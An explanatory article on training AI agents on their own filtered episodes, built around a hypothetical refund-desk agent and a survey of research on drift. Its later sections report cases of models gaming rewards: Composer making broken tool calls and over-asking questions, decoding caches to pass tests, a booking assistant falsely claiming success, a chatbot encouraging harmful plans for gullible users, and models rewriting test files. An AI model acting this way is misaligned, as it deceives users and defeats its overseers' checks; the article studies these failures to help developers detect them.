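# Fine-tuning AI agents on their own selected episodes: how behaviour drifts and how to test for it

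## How an agent is trained on its own episodes

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that runs it, and it carries out tasks over several steps by calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. The record of each task is called an episode (also called a "trajectory" or "rollout" in research papers). It contains the instructions, the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the results they returned and the outcome. Some developers select the good episodes and train the same model further on them, so that the next version more often does what worked before.

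A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that an assistant which seems to remember its user is only reading back text from a separate database. A better prompt or a file of stored notes would also leave the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights, so it can affect any later task, including tasks unrelated to the training episodes.

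### One round at a refund desk

As a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a month. The agent can look up an order, read the returns policy, issue a refund or pass the request to staff. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, finds that the courier delivered it nine days ago, checks the policy, refunds the customer and sends a short reply. The software logs all of this as one episode.

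Next, the shop scores each episode. Nobody there has time to read all 10,000, so the shop counts an episode as a success if the ticket closes and the customer does not return within seven days. Real vendors use similar rules. SparrowDesk (2026), which sells customer-support software, counts a conversation as resolved when the customer replies with something like "It worked" and writes nothing more for 24 hours. It can also assume a resolution when the customer leaves without replying.

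Silence is easy to measure but hard to interpret, since the customer may be happy, may have given up or may have phoned instead. On the user forum of Intercom, another vendor, one user complained in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (2026) that many conversations in the "assumed resolved" category were unresolved. In a second post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a user asks about customers who return through another channel. The two posts don't give an error rate, but the shop's rule has both weaknesses.

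The next step is curation, the choice of which logged episodes enter the training set. Suppose 7,000 of the 10,000 pass the seven-day rule. The shop can keep them all or add a second filter, such as having a staff member read a sample. The developer fine-tunes the model on the remaining episodes and runs the new version on a regression suite, a fixed set of tasks used to check every new version for regressions, which are things the old version did acceptably and the new one does not. If the suite reveals no serious regressions, the shop releases the new version, and the tickets it answers become the following month's log.

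One pass through these steps is called a round. Each round's new version of the agent produces the episodes for the next round, so its habits determine which episodes are available to select. For example, if a new version stops offering replacements, the next log will contain few replacement episodes, good or bad.

The model version that produced the log also matters. Episodes are on-policy when they come from the same version of the model that the developer is now training. October's log is on-policy for a training run that starts from October's version. But a ticket from 30 October is not labelled until 6 November, and if the shop releases a new version before then, that episode comes from a model no longer in service.

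### What the fine-tuning step minimises

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces of about a word or less, and assign a probability to every possible next token. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the agent's tokens in the kept episodes more probable. The quantity it minimises, the loss, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{e \in K}\;\sum_{i \in A(e)} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

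Here θ is the weights, *K* is the set of kept episodes, *A(e)* is the set of positions in episode *e* that the agent itself wrote, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the token at position *i*, and *y<sub><i</sub>* is everything before it, including tool results. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) fine-tunes a tool-using model on 30,395 demonstrations with this loss, averaged over episodes.

A token with probability 0.99 adds 0.01 to the training loss, while one at 0.5 adds 0.69 and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Most tokens in an agent's own output were likely when it produced them, so training acts mainly on the places where the agent made a less likely choice in a kept episode.

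The formula has no term for whether a step was a good idea. If the agent first looked up the wrong order, then the right one, and the ticket closed, both lookups count in full. Because the loss is a plain sum, an episode with 2,000 agent tokens contributes ten times as many terms as one with 200, which gives it more weight unless the developer divides each episode's loss by its length.

Tool results stay in the context but are left out of the loss sum, which developers call masking. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats masking as mandatory. A model trained to predict tool results tends to write a plausible result instead of calling the tool. At the refund desk, it would invent a delivery date instead of looking it up. The loss keeps falling smoothly even as this problem develops.

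The rule may not always hold. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on 50,000 episodes of work at a computer terminal, once with the terminal's output masked and once without. On a benchmark of unseen terminal tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 4.5% of tasks in a single attempt with masking and 4.4% without, and the 8-billion-parameter model solved 9.2% and 7.9%. Neither model collapsed without masking, but the software in that setting always inserts the real output after each command, which removes much of the danger the guide describes.

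They also found that the standard method, which masks the terminal's responses and trains only on the agent's own tokens, left the model worse at predicting those responses than it had been before any fine-tuning. This unintended change didn't show in the task scores, which rose. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the unmasked version scored higher than the masked one at the smaller model size (7.2% against 5.6%) but lower at the larger (11.0% against 12.3%), so masking remains a reasonable default for the shop.

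### Using the bad episodes too

Fine-tuning on kept episodes in effect multiplies each episode by one or by zero. Reinforcement learning multiplies it by a score that can be negative, so that a bad episode makes its own tokens less probable:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{e} R(e) \sum_{i \in A(e)} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

*R(e)* is positive for an episode that went better than expected and negative for one that went worse. The sum now runs over all logged episodes.

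On fresh on-policy data, the first small step of supervised fine-tuning on successful episodes points, on average, in the same direction as the first step of reinforcement learning. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed in *STaR* that the gradient of the expected number of correct answers weights each sample by one if its answer is right and zero if it is wrong, which is what a filter does. Subtracting an average score from every episode's score, so that failures become negative, makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected direction. After the first step, supervised fine-tuning keeps pushing the probability of a fixed set of episodes towards one, while reinforcement learning usually draws new episodes and makes the bad ones less likely.

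When data is limited, failed episodes are also useful for training. Suppose the agent once paid out on an order it had never looked up, and the customer disputed the amount. Training on that episode with a negative score directly makes the agent less likely to skip the lookup. Dropping the episode has only an indirect effect, because training on the kept episodes makes the behaviour in them more likely and so leaves less probability for the mistake.

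A shop that has only live logs will find many of the standard training methods hard to use. Zhang and colleagues used the GRPO algorithm, which compares several attempts at the same task. They ran each task 16 times and checked the results automatically, but a shop can't rerun a real customer's complaint 16 times. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel illustrates the general problem with online shopping, where a thousand agents cannot practise one checkout on the real Amazon site. The developer can build a simulated shop, have a second model score each logged episode separately, or filter the logged episodes, which is the least work.

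### Training a small add-on

Fine-tuning need not touch every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original model and trains a small addition to some or all of its weight matrices. For a matrix *W* the fine-tuned model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where *B* is tall and thin, *A* is short and wide, *r* (the rank) is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, and α is a constant that sets the size of the change. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16 its adapter holds 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The adapter is a separate small file, and a developer who removes it has the original model back.

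In many cases, training adapters instead of the full model loses little quality. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at small ranks, but that adapters on the attention layers alone do worse, even with the same number of trainable weights. The lab's *LoRA Primer* adds that adapters need a learning rate (the size of each training step) about ten times larger than full fine-tuning does, which people forget when they reuse old settings. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that training adapters takes roughly 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

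A frozen model with a small adapter can still behave quite differently from the original. The adapter takes part in the computation for every input, so an addition large enough to change how the agent handles refunds can change other behaviour as well. Models can also differ internally even when they score the same. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure.

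### Where the loop came from and who runs it

The loop is older than today's agents. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, in which a model wrote out its reasoning on questions with known answers and was fine-tuned on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, over repeated rounds. Their 6-billion-parameter model reached 72.5% on a test of common sense, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop to translation, using a learned scoring model and a rising threshold instead of known answers to select the training data. The average score on one dataset rose from 70.9 to 83.1 over two rounds, as measured by the same scoring model that had done the filtering. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified the method for mathematics and code, and *ReST meets ReAct*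 (Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) applied it to an agent that reasons in several steps. STaR and ReST differ in a way that still matters to anyone who sets up a loop. STaR retrained the original model on the new data in every round, to avoid overfitting, whereas ReST trained each version from the one before.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with training rounds so short that training is almost continuous. It works with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, but is an independent Princeton project (The Decoder, *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*). Serving, environments, scoring and training run in parallel, so the agent answers one request while the system scores its previous answer. A scoring model looks at each action and what came next, such as a user's reply, an error message or a passing test. It rates the action +1, −1 or 0 several times,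 and the majority rating becomes the reward. Training uses bad turns as well as good ones. When a reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the scoring model turns it into a short hint, and training moves the model towards the probabilities it would have produced with that hint in its prompt.

In the main experiment, language models played three users: a student who wanted homework that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The system ran a training step after every 16 samples. When all three users shared one model, its first reply began to satisfy them reliably after 10.3 sessions on average, against 14.5 for Mem0, a memory system that leaves the weights unchanged. With a separate model for each user, the averages were nearly equal (15.0 against 15.1). The criteria were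 superficial. Grading counted as detailed if it was at least 100 tokens long, and comments counted as friendly if they contained phrases like "well done!" The experiment therefore shows how quickly a model can adapt to a signal from use, but the session count does not measure the quality of the grading.

Commercial coding agents are trained on their episodes with real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its Composer model on user interactions, tests it and ships a new version as often as every five hours. This pace keeps the data almost fully on-policy. It is less clear how widespread the practice is. Patel complains that the large laboratories mostly waste what they could learn from deploying their models.

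### What counts as drift

Every round of training is meant to change the model. Drift is a difference in how two versions behave on the same inputs that the training was not supposed to cause. The inputs must be the same because the figures on a shop's dashboard change for many reasons besides drift.

Say the refund agent approved 62% of requests in October and 70% in November, after a new release. More generous weights could explain the rise, but so could a batch of faulty kettles. If *b* is the approval rate, and *O* and *N* are the October and November tickets, then

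$$b_{\text{new}}(N) - b_{\text{old}}(O) = \big[b_{\text{new}}(N) - b_{\text{old}}(N)\big] + \big[b_{\text{old}}(N) - b_{\text{old}}(O)\big]$$

The shop has to run the old version on November's tickets to separate the effect of the new weights from the effect of the change in tickets. If the old version would have approved 68% of them, the new weights account for two points of the rise and the tickets for six. Whether those two points are drift depends on what the shop wanted from the training. This calculation only works if both versions run with the same prompt and tools. If the shop also extends its returns window in the prompt on release day, it can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the new weights. The same version can also answer the same ticket differently from one run to the next, so each version needs several runs per ticket. A gap between the versions is not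 evidence of drift if it is no larger than the gap between two sets of runs of the old version.

It is harder to give different versions of an agent the same inputs than it is with a chatbot, because what an agent sees at step five depends on what it did at step four. Zhang and colleagues recorded how uncertain each version was along the episodes it produced itself, then held the inputs fixed by having every version score the same 200 recorded episodes. The shop can also use fixed inputs by stopping old episodes at chosen points and comparing what each version would do next. This comparison can't show how the rest of the episode would go after a new decision. If the new version asks for a photograph of the kettle where the old one paid, the log doesn't contain the customer's reply, so the shop needs a test environment that can respond.

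## What keeping only successful episodes teaches

The shop with the refund desk only chooses which episodes to keep, and never tells its model how to treat a customer. That choice acts as a reward, because each round makes a way of handling tickets more common in proportion to how often it passes the filter, regardless of why it passes.

### The arithmetic of selection

Let *k(e)* be the chance that the shop keeps episode *e*. It is a chance, not a certainty, because the seven-day rule depends partly on things outside the agent's control, such as whether a customer bothers to write again. If version *t* of the model produces the episode with probability *p<sub>t</sub>(e)*, the episode's share of the kept data is *p<sub>t</sub>(e)k(e)* divided by the overall pass rate. The fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model produces each episode exactly as often as it occurs in the kept data, so a perfectly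 fitted model satisfies

$$p_{t+1}(e) = \frac{p_t(e)\,k(e)}{\sum_{e'} p_t(e')\,k(e')}$$

Over *n* rounds the factors multiply:

$$p_n(e) \;\propto\; p_0(e)\,k(e)^n$$

Suppose the agent has two ways of handling a request. In 90% of episodes it checks the returns policy first, and 70% of those pass the filter. In the other 10% it refunds at once, and 95% of those pass, since a customer who already has the money has little reason to write again. After one round, refunding at once makes up 0.10 × 0.95 / (0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.95) of the agent's behaviour, which is 13%. Later rounds go the same way:

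| Rounds | Refunds at once | Checks policy first | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 72.5% |
| 1 | 13% | 87% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 34% | 66% | 78.5% |
| 10 | 70% | 30% | 87.5% |
| 15 | 92% | 8% | 92.9% |

The pass rate on the shop's dashboard rises every round, but nothing there shows that the agent has mostly stopped reading the policy. The speed of this shift depends on the ratio of the two pass rates. Here that ratio is 0.95/0.70, so the odds that the agent refunds at once grow by 36% a round.

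The formula assumes that the model fits the kept data exactly and that each round trains only on episodes from the latest version. Real training usually fits the data less closely, which slows the change. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains an agent to operate a computer, departs from the second assumption. To avoid drift in the optimisation, every round of its supervised stage restarts from the same base model and trains on all the verified episodes collected so far. If the shop did the same and pooled equal numbers of kept episodes from every round, refunding at once would reach only 19% after five rounds and 22% after ten.

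The table can also be too optimistic because it treats every ticket as having the same pass rates. The formula applies to each ticket separately, since the customers decide which tickets arrive. Suppose the policy rules out a refund on 30% of tickets. When the agent checks first, it refunds the other 70% and those episodes all pass, but every customer it turns down writes back, so those episodes fail. The average pass rate for checking is still 70%, but the kept data contains no example of the agent checking the policy and correctly refusing a refund. A perfectly fitted model that could recognise the tickets where a refund is ruled out would pay out on all of them after a single round, and refunding at once would jump from 10% to 37% of all tickets. Averages over a whole log can therefore hide a fast change on the tickets where the agent should refuse.

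### Where repeated curation ends up

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed the same kind of loop for image generators. Popular image services offer four pictures for each request, the user picks one, and the picks find their way into later training data. In the mathematical model, the generator draws *K* samples *x*, and a user picks one with probability proportional to *e<sup>r(x)</sup>*, where *r(x)* measures how much users like it. The next version of the generator then fits the picked samples. When *K* is very large, the result is

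$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

This is the shop's formula with *e<sup>r</sup>* in place of *k*. A smaller *K* weakens the effect, because no sample can become more than *K* times as likely in one round.

The formula connects curation to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. That method maximises the average reward *r* minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The best solution is proportional to *p*<sub>0</sub>*e<sup>r/β</sup>*. The result of *n* rounds of curation has the same form, with β = 1/*n* and, in the shop's case, the logarithm of the pass rate as the hidden reward. After ten rounds, the penalty for moving away from the original model is therefore a tenth of what it was after one. *Agent Q* (2024) makes the same point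 about agents trained on filtered episodes, where only the limit on the number of rounds keeps the model near its starting point. If a shop runs a round every month with no end date, the penalty keeps shrinking even though nobody has decided to reduce it.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that in each round the average of *e<sup>r</sup>*, where *r* is the reward, grows by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so curation has the most effect where outcomes differ most. In the limit, the variance vanishes and the model produces only its highest-scoring outputs. If the starting model gives these outputs some positive probability, they also keep their original proportions relative to each other. Selection on its own can't create a behaviour that had no probability at the start, but it can make a very rare one dominant. If one episode in a thousand showed a third habit that passed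 99% of the time, that habit would eventually replace the other two.

Mixing in data from a fixed source, such as human-made examples or samples from the original model, limits how far the model moves. The expected reward still ends up higher than at the start, but Ferbach and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the fixed source stays below −log(1 − λ(*K* − 1)), where λ is the ratio of curated to fixed data and *K* is the number of candidates each curated sample is chosen from. The bound holds only for λ below 1/(*K* − 1). With four candidates, it therefore applies only if curated samples make up less than a quarter of the training data, far less than a developer who wants to learn from logs would like.

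Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, and 2,500 were selected for retraining. When the score was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed towards aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another run the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. That rule didn't specify any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes grew steadily more uneven. Similarly, the refund shop selects episodes by whether customers write back, which in effect selects them by policy checks. When a third of the image data was curated and the rest was real, the classes stayed roughly even.

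These results are about images, and the collapse theorem assumes that the model can fit any distribution exactly. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) provides some evidence that narrowing is not inevitable in agents. During reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks, both the average score and the score for the best of several attempts at each task rose. If training had only concentrated the model on solutions it already favoured, the best-of-several score should have stayed flat. But Cursor scored groups of attempts on a broad set of tasks and never reused a prompt, which is very different from fine-tuning on past episodes that passed a filter.

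The theory also assumes that users' preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets them change along with the model, which alters where the loop settles. At the refund desk, customers who learn that the shop pays without checking may send more claims that would have failed a check, and they will not complain when those claims are paid. Some may be dishonest from the start, and the filter would keep their successful frauds because they take the money and don't write again. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), where adversaries influenced which images entered the training set, adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the loop.

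### What the kept episodes leave out

Of the shop's 10,000 episodes, 3,000 fail the seven-day rule and drop out of the training data. The remaining 7,000 still contain some mistakes, such as a wrong order number that the agent noticed and corrected, but few that led a customer to come back. The model therefore gets little evidence about which errors matter.

Dropping failures can still be reasonable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that training against failed episodes can wreck a model, and that removing them gives the objective an upper limit, which makes training stable. But removing them also discards the information they contain. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reviews work on how much that information matters, including an argument that the GRPO algorithm reduces to a filtered and repeated form of supervised fine-tuning under the usual assumptions. In that work, the version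 of this fine-tuning that performed comparably to GRPO used negative samples as well as positive ones.

When a customer abandons a task, the seven-day rule counts their silence as success, so the shop trains the agent to repeat the useless replies that made the customer give up. If the shop instead required a message such as "it worked", it would drop that episode, but also thousands in which satisfied customers just closed the window. Under either rule, the training data doesn't show the model that anyone gave up. Episodes that crashed or timed out may never be scored.

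The filter also rejects some correct behaviour. If a claim looks fraudulent, the agent should hand it to staff. But staff take a few days and the customer writes to ask what is happening, so only 40% of these episodes pass the filter, compared with 95% when the agent pays the claim. By the same formula, an agent that starts by handing over 90% of suspicious claims would hand over 40% after three rounds and 11% after five. The filter can also reject episodes where the agent asks for a photograph of the damage and the customer drops the matter for a week before returning. The kept data will therefore include plenty of cases where acting worked, but too few where stopping or asking was right.

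A developer can repair this by giving inaction a value of its own. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how Cursor did so for Tab, its feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept with probability *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

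$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best when it makes a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. These changes almost cancel (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so for the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw many fewer bad ones. Fine-tuning on accepted suggestions alone could not have taught the model when to suggest nothing, because that data has no examples of it doing so.

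### Cursor's Composer and its two loopholes

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent, and was unusually open about what went wrong. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates all of the model's weights. Cursor then tests the result, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The short cycle matters because the rewards are noisy, and training on episodes from older versions would raise the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

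For Composer 1.5, the company reports an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The company published no margins of error with these figures. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so improvements in them are better evidence that the optimisation worked than that programmers ended up with better software.

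Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. One involved invalid tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained one, and Composer began to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded episode earns 0. The model didn't need to plan this, because training makes penalised behaviour less likely and failures with broken calls were never penalised.

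Cursor's remedy was to keep the broken calls in the data as negative examples. A developer that trains only on successes doesn't have this exact loophole, because it trains on neither discarded episodes nor failed ones. The loophole appears when a developer adds penalties but still removes some episodes before scoring them. This might happen if the developer upgraded from a simple filter and left its old clean-up scripts in place.

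The other loophole involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. A good coding agent should ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never discouraged asking too much. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not intervened. The company noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour. Composer's reward favoured asking, whereas the filter at the refund desk works against it. A developer can predict the direction of drift only from the details of what the score counts and what it leaves out.

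Other unwanted habits appeared while Cursor was training Composer 2 on simulated tasks. The model left long passages of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool but the terminal. Cursor adds rewards to counter such habits. It also separately tests how the agent handles ambiguous prompts, which can show whether it asks too little, and whether it leaves the code alone when a user has only asked a question.

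Long episodes make all of this harder to control. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets an error and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The one mistake hardly affects the final reward. A success filter is cruder still because it rewards the bad call in full, just as it rewarded the wrong order lookup at the refund desk. For Composer 2.5, Cursor corrected such turns much as OpenClaw-RL does, by adding a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools.

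### What real users catch and what they miss

Jackson and colleagues accept that learning from live use increases the risk of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. But they argue that real users also make hacking harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, while a person with work to finish will notice that it isn't finished. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model, and each attempted hack serves as a bug report.

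This reply is partly right, but it depends heavily on its "if". Users could see Composer's clarifying questions, but their reactions did not stop the habit from growing. Cursor caught it through monitoring. The reply is strongest where the user can check the result quickly and suffers if it is bad, as a programmer does when the code won't run. It is weaker for a security flaw that surfaces a year later, or for the refund customer, who can't see whether the agent checked the policy and benefits if it didn't.

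During training, Cursor's Composer 2.5 sometimes got good results by improper means. In some tasks, the agent had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program, and automatic tests decided the reward. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and decoded its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these shortcuts with monitoring tools. If these had been live tasks, a user who checked only whether the feature worked would have had no reason to object.

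Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) more directly tested the case where the user cannot see what the agent did, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, over repeated rounds of simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting the model acted as a booking assistant whose booking tool always returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the tool calls, and they tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. Within a few rounds the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as if it had never called the tool. The training used both positive and negative ratings, but preliminary runs with a variant of expert iteration, which trains on the better-scoring outputs much as the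 shop does, gave similar results.

A model can learn harmful behaviour even when few users reward it. In a therapy-like setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the model for encouraging harmful plans. The model learned to recognise these users from background details and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Such a change would barely affect an average over all users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the harmful behaviour even when every user was gameable, and in the 2% case the trained model's scores did not differ from the original's.

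Better filtering had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to reject harmful conversations before training, which often reduced the bad behaviour. In the booking task, the trained model stopped lying but began nudging people away from booking, which the judge was less able to recognise. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that remained. This is a milder version of a related problem, in which traits can survive even a correct filter. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, although it improved scores on the standard tests.

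All of these users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. Some details favoured the hypothesis, such as background notes that described gameable users as gullible, although the effect persisted without them. The experiment shows that ordinary training on ratings can produce targeted deception in a small model, but it did not measure how often this happens in commercial products. The best-known case involving the public is OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of 2025, discussed later with releases and rollbacks.

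Later evidence comes from real users, though for milder effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used heart-emoji reactions to replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so they trained a separate model to predict which replies would. The chatbot then produced four candidate replies to each prompt and was trained on the selected one, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This is close to the selection process that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, but with a learned score in place of a person choosing. The same training run also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

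In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on the predicted hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. With too much weight on hearts, the model began ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often used the emoji to close a friendly conversation. Contrary to what Cursor's argument would suggest, real users did not punish this behaviour, which training had produced from their own use of the emoji.

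Some developers still treat direct feedback as a protection against reward hacking. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommendation system, argues that user signals reflect people's real preferences and so carry less risk of reward hacking than a learned reward model. In its live test, training on user signals raised watch time by 0.610%, against 0.537% with the reward model, and video views by 0.647%, against 0.505%. These figures support the claim that user signals are better at raising engagement. They can't show whether people were glad to have watched more, since a system that exploited users' weakness for one more video would produce the same numbers.

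People rarely send a heart to a refusal, so the predictor gave low scores to even correct refusals, which is a further problem for any agent that sometimes has to refuse. Han and colleagues tried to remove such cases from the predictor's training data with a safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They relied on the separate safety reward instead, but both heart-trained versions still had lower safety scores than the baseline.

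## What passes through a filter that works

Suppose the shop repairs its filter so that staff read every episode before training and remove any in which the agent skipped the policy check, invented a delivery date or paid a claim it should have refused. Only good episodes remain, but training on them may still pass bad behaviour to the next version. Fine-tuning copies everything the agent wrote in a kept episode, including the reasoning behind a good decision. The choice of episodes can also carry information that no single episode contains.

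### Honest answers, suspicious reasoning

In 2025, researchers tried to train a model to reward hack using data that contained no hacks. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with some test cases, one of which was wrong. An honest solution fails that test, while a hack passes it by checking for the test's input and returning the incorrect answer listed in the test. The system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat in this way, because otherwise it would get no reward. With that prompt, the model hacked 28% of the time.

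The team then removed the hacks. They drew ten answers per problem to find honest ones even where hacking was common. A second language model judged each answer, and the team also searched the results by hand and threw out two or three hacks the judge had missed. This left 146 honest solutions, each with the reasoning that preceded it.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on these solutions with the original prompt in place made it hack less. But fine-tuning it on the same solutions without that prompt made it hack more than it had before training, on new problems of the same kind. It hacked nearly as much as a model trained only on hacks with the prompt left in. This comparison slightly overstates the effect, because a model trained on hacks under a prompt asking for them may partly learn to follow prompts instead of learning to hack.

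The reasoning probably explains this. Among the kept solutions, 50% mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly gave 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. In its reasoning, the model noted the error and considered adding a special condition to get round it, but then wrote the correct function. Most of the reasoning was more ordinary. Of ten solutions drawn at random, the researchers rated seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

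The prompt makes such a difference because the fine-tuning loss for each token depends on everything before it, including the prompt. Suppose a token that begins a remark about passing the tests has probability 0.5 when the prompt has just demanded it, and 0.05 when the prompt is absent. The token adds 0.69 to the loss with the prompt and 3.0 without it. Training without the prompt therefore has the strongest effect where the missing instruction had shaped the reasoning, and the model learns to bring up the tests unasked. The honest code at the end has less effect because this model would usually have written honest code anyway.

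A model that fitted the data perfectly would also copy the honest endings and never hack on such problems. With 146 examples, the model seems to have become preoccupied with tests faster than it learned not to act on that preoccupation. Results from other models fit this account. After training on the same solutions without the prompt, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini hacked less. Those two had high hacking rates to begin with, so there was more hacking for the honest endings to reduce. Still, every model hacked more after training without the prompt than after training with it.

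The evidence comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. A more informative test would be to train on the code alone, without the reasoning, and see whether the extra hacking disappears, but the researchers did not run it. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's most capable models cheat on tests. They are concerned about any training that makes a model reason more about gaming its reward, because the model might then game it more often, however well the developer detects hacks.

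### Stripping the production prompt from the logs

Developers can save money by removing the prompt before training. The refund agent's instructions might run to several thousand words, and the shop pays to process them on every ticket. If the shop deletes the instructions from the logged episodes and fine-tunes on the rest, the new version should behave as if they were still in its prompt. This technique, called prompt distillation, can be the whole purpose of a fine-tuning project.

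The shop might tell the agent in its prompt that every handover to staff counts against a weekly target. On a suspicious claim, the agent reasons about the target but hands the claim over anyway, and the reviewers rightly keep the episode. If the shop removes the prompt from the episode before training, the new version learns to reason about a target that nobody has mentioned. If the shop later drops the target, editing the prompt won't remove that habit from the weights.

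Prompt distillation can also lose rules that never come up in the kept episodes. For example, if the prompt forbids refunds to a third party's bank account but no customer in those episodes asked for one, a version trained on them without the prompt has had no chance to learn the rule.

A shop's prompt is unlikely to ask for cheating outright, so the effect on its agent should be smaller than in the experiment. Training with the prompt in place is still safer and takes only some extra computing. A shop that needs a shorter prompt should collect the episodes without the lines that put pressure on the agent, because removing those lines afterwards leaves their influence in the agent's reasoning.

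### One bad episode in a hundred

No team can review every episode perfectly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when a few hacks get through the filter. The model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it, so it can pass either by solving the problem or by tampering with the files. The arithmetic is easy to verify separately, so the researchers can identify every false pass.

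Researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes rewrote the checking code when it couldn't find an answer. Smaller models fine-tuned on this data hardly ever hacked at first. The researchers then trained them further by reinforcement learning, with the same corruptible test as the reward, and several began to hack within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking on 96% of problems, although it had not learned to hack when trained by reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first.

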